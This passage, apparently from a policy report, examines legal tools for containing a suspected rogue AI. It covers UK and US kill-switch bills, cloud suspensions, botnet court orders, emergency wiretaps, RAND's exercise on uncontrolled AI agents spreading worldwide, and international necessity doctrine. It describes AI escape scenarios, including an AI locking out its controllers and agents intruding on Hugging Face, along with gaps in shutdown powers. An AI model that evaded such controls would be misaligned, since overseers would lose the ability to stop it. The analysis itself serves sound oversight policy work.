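Sobel did not press the clause to a vote. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government's bill already contained a suitable power. This would let the secretary of state direct a regulated organisation when a compromise of its systems, "or the threat of it", creates a risk to national security. Narayan said this could mean ordering an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. The power's threshold is lower than Sobel's, because a threat is enough and there need be no prospect of catastrophe. The bill regulates data centres, so the power would cover some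 of the machines on which a rogue AI might run, but it is less clear that it would cover the AI's developer. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the regulated digital services, to find out whether the bill already covered generative AI.

They and Baroness Harding also revived Sobel's clause, extending it to companies that provide AI systems on a large scale and adding prison sentences of up to two years. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that this version made the problem with the court challenge worse. Adding the penalties changed the paragraph numbers, but the clause on the High Court still uses the old ones, so the right of challenge now applies to the paragraph on prison sentences. Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would let the AI Security Institute require a developer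 to suspend a model, even if no incident has occurred, when the model fails the institute's safety standards and its capabilities pose a "material risk" to essential systems.

Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reported on 7 September that peers were calling for the emergency power. The government rejected it within days, on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot, 2026, relaying a BBC report). This is a good objection to using a shutdown against a model that foreign criminals can misuse. It is much weaker when a rogue AI is running in a British data centre, because closing the data centre stops that copy, though not any copies abroad.

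The government has since put more effort into investigating incidents than into powers to stop them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such access could speed up confirmation, provided inspectors can use it during an incident and not only afterwards.

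### Klaassen and Frazier's criticism, and the sponsors' case

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

The criticism about who decides is only partly fair to the American bill, which names the homeland security secretary. But the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so a company could receive orders from two departments under different standards. The bill is clear about what would be shut off when a developer runs the model itself, but it provides almost nothing for copies elsewhere. The objection about justification is the strongest, because the American bill requires an incident but no particular amount of evidence that it happened, and the EU's test is vaguest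 for its most drastic measure. The British government has rejected Sobel's clause, which has the clearest threshold.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises a different objection to the American bill. It opens with a scenario it attributes to science fiction, in which a rogue AI has locked its controllers out by changing the passwords on its servers. If that happened, an order to the developer would achieve nothing, however good the evidence behind it. Lieu and Moran could answer that this is why the bill requires companies to maintain a working means of shutdown in advance. But anyone who stole control of that mechanism could shut down a model at will, so it would need strong protection.

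In July, three months before Klaassen and Frazier wrote, Lieu and Moran pointed out that no law requires the developers of powerful models to keep a functioning ability to intervene. The part of the bill requiring this ability needs no evidentiary threshold, because the ability harms nobody until someone uses it. To show public support for this part, they cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though that doesn't mean those voters favoured giving the government power to use it.

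In support of the order power, Lieu argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill would improve on the process used in June, since the secretary would have to report to Congress on the determination behind an order, and the company would have an answer within about a week. But the emergency power would probably not have applied in June, so a government with the same fear and the same evidence would still have had to use export law. Amazon's researchers had found a way past a safeguard, but nobody had publicly reported that either model had concealed anything, escaped control or caused the required damage.

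## How botnet takedowns and emergency wiretaps proceed before a full hearing

Much of the first response to a rogue AI would need no new law. Cloud companies already suspend accounts on suspicion, and American judges sometimes let one side act before hearing the other. In a few kinds of emergency, officials can act first and seek a judge's approval afterwards.

### What providers can do without a court

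A cloud company's power to suspend a customer comes from its contract. Amazon's standard terms have long let it suspend an account once it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. Under Google's terms, Google must reasonably believe that the use could harm its services or other customers. "Could harm" is a weak test, close to reasonable suspicion, and the company itself decides whether a customer's use meets it. Neither contract requires the company to hear from the customer first.

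The teams that handle complaints about customers usually want the traffic's source address, the exact time and extracts from the victim's logs. They need the time because a cloud address can pass from one customer to another within minutes. They then compare the complaint with their own records, which might show a sudden jump in outgoing connections. This evidence of harm is enough to suspend an account.

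American carriers have similar freedom to drop traffic. An appeals court struck down the federal net-neutrality rules in January 2025, and California's law allows reasonable network management. Inspecting the contents of traffic is harder to justify. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting other people's communications, but it lets a provider's staff do so when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's "rights or property". That exception covers an attack on the carrier's own network more clearly than an attack on someone else's.

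An American customer whose provider acted by mistake usually has little recourse. Standard cloud contracts exclude liability for lost profits and cap damages, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable. A federal appeals court applied Section 230 to security software in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that the law does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product to stifle competition. Whether an AI agent's traffic counts as objectionable material is an open question.

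EU law requires more. A 2015 regulation bars internet providers from blocking traffic except for a few purposes, such as keeping the network, the services on it or users' equipment secure. A block may last only as long as necessary, and national regulators can penalise providers that exceed these limits. Under the Digital Services Act, a cloud company that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the customer its reasons, including the facts it relied on, by the time the suspension takes effect. National contract law determines what the company owes for a mistaken suspension, and in many member states a company cannot exclude its liability for gross negligence.

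In both places, the provider bears only part of the cost of either mistake. The invented cloud company's threshold for isolating a customer rose from 1% to 9% when it counted only its own $2 million loss from a rogue AI. The 9% figure assumed the company would pay the customer's whole $200,000 loss if the suspicion was wrong. If its contract limits that payment to a $20,000 refund, the threshold is 0.02 / 2.02, or about 1% again. The two omissions happen to cancel out here, but with other numbers the company could act much too quickly or much too slowly.

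Providers are more cautious when an outsider asks them to disable someone's servers. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) says that American companies hosting criminals' machines have "uniformly required a court order". The paper defends Microsoft's lawsuits against cybercriminals, which Hogan-Burney helped to run as a manager at the company.

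### An ex parte order against a botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that take instructions from a criminal's servers. Necurs, one of the largest, infected more than nine million computers, which its operators used or rented out for spam, theft and ransomware. In March 2020 Microsoft sued two unknown operators in a New York court and asked for an ex parte order, which a judge grants after hearing only the side that requests it.

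Microsoft had a great deal of evidence about the Necurs botnet. Its *New action to disrupt world's largest online criminal network* describes eight years of tracking and planning. In one 58-day period, investigators watched a single infected computer send 3.8 million spam emails. The most important evidence concerned domain names. Each infected machine ran an algorithm that produced a long, changing list of domains to try, so if the authorities seized one, the criminals could register another. *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet*, by Shadowserver, a non-profit that helped with the operation, explains that researchers worked out the algorithm and calculated all of the about 6.1 million names it would produce over the next 25 months.

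*Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2021) defines these names as the output of the botnet's own software running on laboratory machines, and "not subject to discretion". A judge did not have to take the list on trust, because any expert who doubted it could run the software and compare the results.

Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets two conditions for a temporary restraining order without notice. First, a sworn statement must contain specific facts that "clearly show" the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the court can hear the other side. Second, the applicant's lawyer must certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. In botnet cases, the reason for not giving notice is that operators who knew about the order would move their servers.

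The order expires after 14 days at most. The court can extend it once for the same period for good cause, but a longer extension needs the other side's consent. The court must hold a hearing as early as possible on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. If the applicant does not pursue the matter at that hearing, the court must dissolve the order. Anyone the order restrains can, on two days' notice, ask the court to lift it.

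In three recent cases the second decision came near the end of the 28 days:

| Botnet or malware, and who sued | Restraining order | Preliminary injunction | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necurs (Microsoft) | 5 March 2020 | 31 March 2020 | 26 |
| BadBox 2.0 (Google) | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 28 |
| Amadey and StealC (Microsoft) | 11 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 26 |

The BadBox injunction, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), lists four things the applicant must show: irreparable harm, a likelihood of winning (or at least a substantial question about who would win), hardships that tip in its favour, and a public interest in the injunction. The judge noted that the same standard applies to the first order and the later injunction. The 28 days therefore give the defendants a chance to answer but do not raise the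 amount of evidence the applicant needs.

Judges can decide within a day. Microsoft sued on 10 June and had its order on 11 June, according to the filings listed in its *Amadey-StealC* (2026). Preparing the evidence takes much longer. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that investigators had linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May alone. Microsoft says AI cut some of the code analysis from hours or days to minutes, so this stage may be getting faster.

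Often only one side appears at the later hearing as well. The operators of Necurs never appeared, and in September 2021 the court made the injunction permanent by default. In *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (2021), law professors Lubin and Marinotti object that Microsoft uses temporary orders to reach permanent goals without proving its case at trial. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that defendants get repeated notice, in their own language where it is known, and can come to court at any time.

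Some defendants do appear in court. According to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*, two men whom Google had accused of running a botnet persuaded a judge in 2022 to set aside a default against them, partly by arguing that they had never been served. They later lost after failing to cooperate in handing over evidence. An innocent customer would have much more reason to appear.

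### Who pays when an order is wrong

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the appeals judge Richard Posner wrote the test for a preliminary injunction as algebra. A court should grant one if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the probability that the applicant would win at trial, Hp is the harm to the applicant if the court wrongly refuses, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if it wrongly grants. This is the same inequality that produced the threshold formula, with different letters. Few judges do the arithmetic, but the factors they weigh are much the same.

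Courts issuing botnet orders tend to set Hd, the cost to the defendants if the accusation is false, at zero. The Necurs court found that the defendants would suffer "no cognizable injury" from an order to stop illegal conduct, and the BadBox court saw no reason to let the defendants continue. This reasoning is circular because the defendants lose nothing only if the accusation is true. If Hd really were zero, even very weak evidence would justify an order. The evidence in these cases was strong and the mistake did little damage, but a court that reasoned this way about disconnecting a cloud region could make a serious error.

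The losses can also fall on people who are not defendants. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an ex parte order against a botnet of about 18,000 computers that used web addresses from the company Vitalwerks. Lubin and Marinotti quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that the operation cut off nearly 5 million innocent subdomains, or about 280 for every hijacked computer. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call it a brief outage and blame the technical work rather than the order. They add that nobody could have warned Vitalwerks, because it seemed to be complicit with the criminals.

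That defence is weak, because when Microsoft settled with Vitalwerks in July 2014, less than two weeks after the seizure, it said it was confident that the company had not been knowingly involved. Microsoft had acted in secret because it wrongly suspected the provider, and it corrected the mistake soon after seeing the provider's evidence. Since then, according to Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, Microsoft has consulted governments and trusted outside experts before filing, and has contacted the infrastructure companies that must carry out the order.

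Rule 65 requires the applicant to post a bond to compensate any party the order wrongly restrains. In Microsoft's botnet cases the bonds ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, which Lubin and Marinotti call "absurdly low". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that the bond should reflect the cost to the party under the order, and that machines used only for crime have no lawful value. They may be right about such machines. But a $250,000 bond would cover about one eight-thousandth of the $2 billion lost in a mistaken regional cut-off, and the rule does not provide it for customers who were never parties to the case. The federal government does not have to post a bond.

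The two sides also disagree about whether judges can check what they are signing. Lubin and Marinotti say judges lack the expertise to assess lists of internet addresses, especially when nobody argues the other side. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey point out that judges question witnesses in these cases and regularly decide disputes about cancer drugs and nuclear physics. In an ordinary patent case, however, each side pays experts to find the other's mistakes. Lubin and Marinotti suggest bringing in court-appointed experts, as the foreign-intelligence court can, or at least letting the hosting companies speak for their customers. The BadBox order offers those customers a more modest protection by requiring hosts to move any unrelated content to new domains, notify its owners and give them the name of a lawyer at Google's law firm.

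### Code that the FBI deleted from private servers

In early 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them at the end of March. A federal court in Texas approved a warrant on 9 April, and the FBI ran an operation on 13 April to remove the shells.

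The warrant required probable cause to believe that the servers held evidence or tools of a computer crime. This was easier to show because each shell had its own file name and location. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* explains that agents copied the shells and sent a command through each one that made the server delete only that file. The agents did not repair the flaws or search for other malware, so a server could still be open to attack.

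The owners had not agreed to this. The FBI tried to tell them afterwards, by email or through their internet providers. Lubin and Marinotti doubt that Rule 41, which governs search warrants, allows a mass clean-up of other people's computers. A 2016 amendment expressly lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across five or more judicial districts, so the warrant's geographical reach is fairly secure. Their objection to the deletion itself is stronger, because the amendment covers seizing or copying information and does not mention erasing it.

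They also ask what would have happened if the command had damaged a server. The FBI kept this risk small by deleting only one known file. The delay also helped, because owners had six weeks to act first and the government intervened only where the milder approach had failed.

A restraining order leads to a scheduled hearing where the government has to justify itself again. The warrant did not, so an owner who objected would have had to start a case. That may be acceptable for deleting a file that no owner wanted, but it would be much harder to accept for switching off a customer's AI system, because the customer may have a good explanation that the judge has not heard.

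### Wiretaps that a judge approves afterwards

American law normally requires a judge's approval before the government listens to private communications. Two statutes let officials start without it in an emergency.

| | Wiretap Act | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | An officer designated by a senior Justice Department official or a chief state or local prosecutor | The attorney general or certain senior deputies |
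| What counts as an emergency | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organised crime | A need for foreign intelligence before officials could obtain an order |
| Evidence needed at the start | A reasonable determination that grounds for an order exist | A reasonable determination that the factual basis for an order exists |
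| Deadline for applying to a judge | 48 hours | 7 days, and a judge must hear of the decision when officials make it |
| If the judge refuses | Listening stops, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the person named in the application gets notice | Surveillance stops, and officials lose almost all use of what they learned, with an exception for threats to life |

Both statutes postpone the judge's decision, but neither lowers the standard of evidence, however urgent the case. A judge needs probable cause to approve an ordinary wiretap, so an officer who starts an emergency one must reasonably conclude that probable cause already exists. In foreign-intelligence cases, the government needs probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, but it need not show that anyone has committed a crime.

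Congress has kept the 48-hour deadline it set in 1968, but it has lengthened the foreign-intelligence deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours after the attacks of September 2001 and seven days in 2008. Lawmakers can easily write a short deadline into law and later extend it when the officials who have to meet it ask for more time.

In a typical year, judges refuse no more than a handful of several thousand wiretap applications, but the published figures do not show how many of those were emergencies. The foreign-intelligence court received 1,614 applications of all kinds in 2017. It refused 26 entirely and 50 in part, and changed another 391. The government must tell congressional committees how many emergency cases the court later approved or refused, but those reports are largely secret.

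A low refusal rate can mean that officials are careful, that judges are lenient, or that applicants fix weak applications before a formal decision. Reggie Walton, then the foreign-intelligence court's presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that over three months the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it. This rate of changes is a much better sign of scrutiny than the refusal rate.

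Even a judge who scrutinizes one side's evidence cannot weigh facts that side leaves out. The same court approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications, and the department later conceded that the last two had lacked probable cause. A judge who hears only from a frightened victim, or only from a developer, could miss important facts in the same way.

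The penalty for an emergency wiretap that a court later refuses to approve is also specific to surveillance. The court can forbid the government to use the recording, which removes much of the reason for making it, but it cannot undo an outage that a containment measure has already caused. The nearest equivalents for containment are restoring service at once and paying for the losses. Without either, a refusal would not penalize the people who ordered the measure.

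### What carries over to a rogue AI

Postponing review without lowering the standard carries over well to drastic measures but poorly to mild ones. The threshold for cutting off the invented region was 29%, and an official who had to meet it before acting and defend the decision to a judge within 48 hours would have good reason to be careful. Isolating one customer, however, was worthwhile at 1.9%, far short of probable cause. Contracts are a better basis for mild measures because they let a provider act on weak evidence, provided that it compensates customers who turn out to be innocent.

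Orders against a suspected rogue AI can also be made to expire automatically, as restraining orders do. The June order against Anthropic applied until further notice, whereas a restraining order would have ended after 14 days unless the government had shown good cause for an extension. Like any provisional measure, such an order could lapse while a rogue system is still running, but 28 days, with an extension, may often be enough. The METR and Redwood investigators took 28 days from their first visit to OpenAI to their published report, although they did not cover the safeguards or the training.

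A court could also follow these operations in preserving evidence. The FBI copied each web shell before deleting it, and the BadBox order required hosts to keep the disabled machines intact. In the Necurs case, Shadowserver and its partners redirected infected computers to sinkholes, which are servers that defenders control. The redirection cut off the criminals and showed who the victims were, as around 155,000 internet addresses contacted the sinkholes each day. Redirecting a suspected rogue AI's traffic somewhere investigators can study it would be more useful than only blocking it.

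These procedures are harder to use quickly enough against a rogue AI. Microsoft spent years preparing before it went to court over Necurs, and the FBI acted 42 days after Microsoft announced the Exchange attacks. By comparison, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours. Getting a judge's signature within a day helps little if the applicant needs a month to write the affidavit.

The suspect may also move in the meantime, as botnets already do, and courts have adapted to this. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) describes a court order against the Trickbot botnet, obtained after investigators watched infected machines take instructions from particular servers. Bajak (2020), in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*, dates the order to 6 October, six days before Microsoft announced the operation. According to Lubin and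 Marinotti, the order let Microsoft send hosting companies new addresses as the criminals moved, without going back to the judge each time.

That is fast, but it lets a private company decide whom the order covers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025) describes a compromise Microsoft hopes for in its case against the operators of Lumma, another malware network. A court-appointed monitor could quickly authorise the seizure of new domains. Such a monitor would suit a rogue AI case better than repeated trips to a judge, but the job would be harder than with a botnet. Researchers could calculate Necurs' next 25 months of addresses because an algorithm generated them. An AI agent can choose its next machine for reasons nobody has worked out, and it may rent that machine from the same company as thousands of innocent customers.

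A judge could check that an address is attacking a hospital about as easily as in a botnet case. It would be harder to check whether any human controls the attacker, because the evidence would be an expert's reading of transcripts that the agent may have altered. Running a program in a laboratory and comparing lists would not settle the question. A court could therefore do fairly well with an order that requires only evidence of harm, but it would need its own expert, with access to the developer's records, for an order that depends on the absence of human control.

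Another advantage in botnet cases is that a person is behind the attack. Microsoft did not need to know the names of the Necurs operators, but it did need to claim that someone was responsible, because much of the law it relied on concerns deliberate wrongdoing. The main federal computer-crime statute, for example, covers anyone who knowingly sends harmful code and intends to cause damage. If an AI did so against the wishes of everyone involved, perhaps nobody broke that law, and the applicant would struggle to show that it was likely to win. A victim could still sue unknown defendants while the cause was unclear, but that claim would weaken as evidence grew that no human had intended the attack.

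## Acting across borders when the attacker is unknown

A court can order companies in its own country to disconnect a suspected rogue AI, but the AI may be running in a data centre abroad. The attacked country's government then has to ask a foreign government for help, or interfere with machines in a country that may have done nothing wrong. The attacked government may have to decide before it knows whether the attacker is a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI that nobody controls.

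### RAND's simulated crisis

RAND explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants, 50 in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the last run had worked in government, but only one of the 12 people in the third run had.

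The story began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. RAND did not tell the participants who was responsible.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw that they could not mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

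The participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be right whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to take disruptive preventive action.

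The second half was set a week later. RAND confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through the world's digital systems and were taking over factories. The agents communicated with nobody, and their motives were unknown. In every run, the participants wanted international cooperation, including with China. They also wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can damage electronics over a wide area.

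Role-play can show what information people ask for and where their plans conflict, but not how likely such an attack is or what real officials would do with lives at stake. RAND does not report how many participants favoured each response, so the exercise is not a survey of official opinion. The participants discussed options that RAND had prepared, and the note-takers were listening for capabilities that the government lacked, so the participants' desire for more capabilities is unsurprising. The conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it is a more reliable finding, because it would exist whoever took part.

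The scenario also influenced which problems came up. Attribution was bound to matter because the organisers had hidden the attacker. By contrast, RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials faced criminals exploiting a known model, the fictional FlowGPT. One of the main questions in those sessions was at what point a series of attacks becomes a national crisis.

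The confirmation of the attacker's identity may be the least realistic part of Robot Insurgency. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days from the break-in to identify the attacker, and outside confirmation took weeks longer. A real Principals Committee might still be weighing several suspects in the second week, with nobody able to confirm which one was responsible.

### Which measures need a culprit

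The threshold formula uses the probability that a suspicion is true, but each measure depends on a different suspicion. To repair a weakness in its own software, a government needs only some reason to think somebody might exploit it. To isolate a machine, it needs evidence that the machine is taking part in the attack. To retaliate against a state, it needs evidence that that state was responsible.

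Suppose, with invented figures, that officials put the chance that China is behind an attack at 45%, terrorists at 20% and a rogue AI at 35%. Retaliating against China would prevent $1 trillion of harm if China is guilty. If it is innocent, retaliation would do $3 trillion of harm, partly by starting a conflict with a country whose help the United States needs. Retaliation is therefore justified only if the chance that China is guilty exceeds 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. China is the most likely suspect, but 45% is far below that threshold. Whoever is responsible, officials should repair the exploited weakness and warn other governments what the attack looks like, without accusing anyone.

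Disconnecting a machine abroad falls between these measures. It requires evidence of where the attack is coming from, but not necessarily of who ordered it. Hugging Face did not have evidence of where its attack was coming from when it disclosed the incident on 16 July. Of two justifications in international law, only one depends on identifying a culprit.

### Countermeasures require a wrongful act by the target state

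A government that disables machines in another country without permission may be violating that country's sovereignty. States disagree about how much interference amounts to a violation, and Britain has questioned whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. A careful government will still want a legal justification. Self-defence is an uncertain one because it requires an "armed attack", and states have not agreed whether a cyberattack that destroys nothing can qualify, or whether the right applies when no state is behind the attack.

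A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) explains why this justification often fails in cyberspace. The target state must already have committed a wrongful act, so a government cannot take countermeasures in advance. The response must also be roughly proportionate to the injury, even if stopping the attack would take more. A lawful countermeasure against one state also does not excuse the damage it does to other states.

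These conditions fit a rogue AI poorly because no state is directing it. A government might still take countermeasures against a country that lets the AI keep running. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out how a group of international lawyers think existing law applies to cyber operations. It includes a duty of due diligence, which requires states to do everything feasible to stop operations from their territory that seriously harm other states' rights. A government would breach this duty if it could disconnect the AI but refused, though not if it lacked the means. Germany accepts that the duty applies in cyberspace, but Israel has rejected it.

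The duty applies only if the government knows about the operation. A warning that includes evidence can therefore change the legal position within hours, because the government receiving it can no longer claim it didn't know.

### Necessity requires a grave and imminent peril

The alternative is the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, defined it in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state can rely on necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act only if:

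1. the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
2. the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
3. the obligation it is breaking does not rule out necessity;
4. it did not contribute to the situation.

None of the conditions for necessity mentions a culprit. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller 2017) points out that a natural disaster could give rise to necessity just as an attack could. But according to the commission's own commentary, the plea will "only rarely" succeed.

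The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) is the leading judgment on how certain the peril must be. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying the project gravely endangered its environment. The court recognised necessity as part of customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states) but rejected Hungary's plea. It held that imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". A peril in the distant future can count as imminent, but only if the delay does not make it "any less certain and inevitable". Serious scientific uncertainty about the dams' effects was not enough to establish a peril.

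This is much stricter than the threshold formula. The formula can justify acting on a 1% chance of catastrophe if the catastrophe is bad enough, but a government that acted on such a chance would probably have no legal excuse. The strictness keeps governments from excusing any intrusion they like by describing a terrible future.

However, the court did not require complete certainty. The commission's commentary accepts some uncertainty about the future, as long as the evidence "reasonably available at the time" clearly shows that the peril exists. The *Tallinn Manual* adds that a state may act only when a reasonable state in similar circumstances would. Its experts also thought that necessity covers harm already under way, and Arimatsu and Schmitt agree. A government whose hospital computers are failing can therefore rely mostly on evidence of harm, since harm is the easiest of the three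 claims about a rogue AI for a victim to establish.

The manual is more permissive about timing, treating a peril as imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. Schaller doubts that this is customary law and thinks it makes the plea easy to abuse, since a government can always say that it would have had no later chance. The manual's test makes some sense for an AI that copies itself, because disconnecting one data centre achieves little once copies are running elsewhere. But the loss of a last opportunity is only a reason to act quickly once someone has established that the peril exists, and is not itself evidence of the peril.

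The legal scholar Caroline Foster makes a related proposal, to be more lenient about imminence when the uncertainty is scientific than when it depends on what a person will decide to do. A rogue AI fits neither category well, because its next move depends on its own choices, but investigators might be able to predict those by experimenting on a copy. Schaller opposes extending this leniency to malicious code, because doing so could seriously increase the risk of escalation. His objection seems at least as strong for a suspected rogue AI, which might turn out to be a foreign intelligence operation.

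### Disconnecting a foreign data centre

Suppose a cyberattack is shutting down hospital computers in one country. Several victims' logs point to a commercial data centre in another country, the host. Analysts believe a rogue AI is running there but cannot prove it. The attacked country's cyber agency has found a way to cut the data centre off from the internet by remotely changing the settings of its routers. The agency could later restore the settings.

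Whether this would be lawful depends mainly on what the attacked government knows about the host.

| Situation | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The host's government is running the attack | Available, if proportionate | Available, if the other conditions hold |
| The host knows about the attack and could stop it, but refuses | Available to states that accept the duty of due diligence | Available, if the other conditions hold |
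| The host wants to stop the attack but cannot | Not available | Available, if the other conditions hold |
| The host is able to disconnect the data centre and is doing so | Not available | Not available, because another way exists |
| Nobody knows who is responsible, and the host does not answer in time | Not available without evidence against the host | Available, if the other conditions hold |
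| Analysts suspect a rogue AI, but it has harmed nobody and no specific harm is likely | Not available | Not available |

The investigators in the opening hypothetical were 95% sure that harmful activity was under way, but put the probability of a rogue AI at only 17%. With the same figures here, necessity might still be available, provided the analysts also had good evidence that the attack was coming from this data centre.

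The "only way" condition is harder to meet. The attacked country can first tell its own carriers to drop traffic from the data centre, which violates no foreign state's rights. If that protects the hospitals, the government cannot plead necessity, even if blocking costs more or is less convenient. Blocking might fail if the attacker relays its traffic through thousands of machines elsewhere.

The government should then call the host, whose authorities can order the data centre to disconnect. The attacker's identity matters again here, because remote disconnection is not the only way to stop the attack if a company or a state controls the system and would stop it when asked. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that a government must also accept lawful help from a third country, such as a tool that repairs the hospitals' systems. A minority thought it need only consider its own capabilities.

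Even if the attacked government had no alternative, it would have to consider what else the data centre runs. If the host's emergency telephone system depends on the data centre, disconnecting it would seriously impair an essential interest of the host. The plea would then fail under Article 25, however good the evidence is and even if the attacked country is losing far more. The threshold formula would weigh the two losses against each other, which Article 25 does not allow. Schaller, drawing on work by the law professor Robert Sloane, doubts that states have accepted this condition as customary law. He worries that this doubt makes it easier for governments to act without considering the effects on others.

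An outsider usually cannot see which services share a data centre, but the host can find out much more easily. This is another good reason to call the host before acting, and to cut off only the suspect machines if possible.

If the AI escaped from a test that the attacked country's own government was running, that government might have contributed too much to the situation to rely on necessity. This is less clear if a private company ran the test. Under the commission's commentary, a contribution rules out necessity only if it is "sufficiently substantial", and the *Tallinn Manual* says that merely failing to protect one's own networks does not count. A host could still argue that a government that knew of dangerous tests and permitted them had done more than fail to protect its networks.

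The method matters too. The manual's experts could not agree whether necessity can ever justify the use of force, and Schaller thinks it cannot. Bombing the data centre would certainly be force, and some of the experts thought a cyber operation that permanently disables equipment could be too. Changing router settings for a day or two is much easier to defend.

Necessity also suspends the obligation only while the peril lasts, so the agency would have to restore the connection afterward. The commission's articles leave open whether the government would owe compensation. The law in effect permits a temporary measure but does not specify who should confirm the suspicion or by when.

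The plea of necessity remains largely untested after cyberattacks. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice showing how governments would invoke it. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since discussed the plea in their statements on cyber operations. The Dutch government gave the example of an attack that makes almost the entire internet inaccessible.

### Abuse and secret evidence

Necessity is open to abuse because it lets a state violate the rights of a country that has done nothing wrong, and the state invoking it is the first to judge whether the conditions are met. Governments have misused it before, as Germany did in both world wars. A false claim about a rogue AI would be convenient cover for sabotaging a rival's data centres. An honest mistake could be almost as dangerous, since the host country would see its machines going offline and might think it was under attack.

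Arimatsu and Schmitt reply that the conditions are strict and that the acting state must justify its action afterwards by an objective standard. Schmitt also edited the *Tallinn Manual*, so their support for its approach is not independent. The safeguard of later justification is often missing, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. It is also slow. Hungary and Slovakia agreed to go to court, but the judgment came eight years after Hungary stopped work.

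Their better argument is that if states could not get help from allies under the plea of necessity, they would be tempted to call a serious cyberattack an armed attack, because self-defence clearly allows allies to join in. That could lead to a military response. The law is unsettled on whether necessity allows allies to help, which matters to countries without the technical skill to disconnect a foreign data centre themselves.

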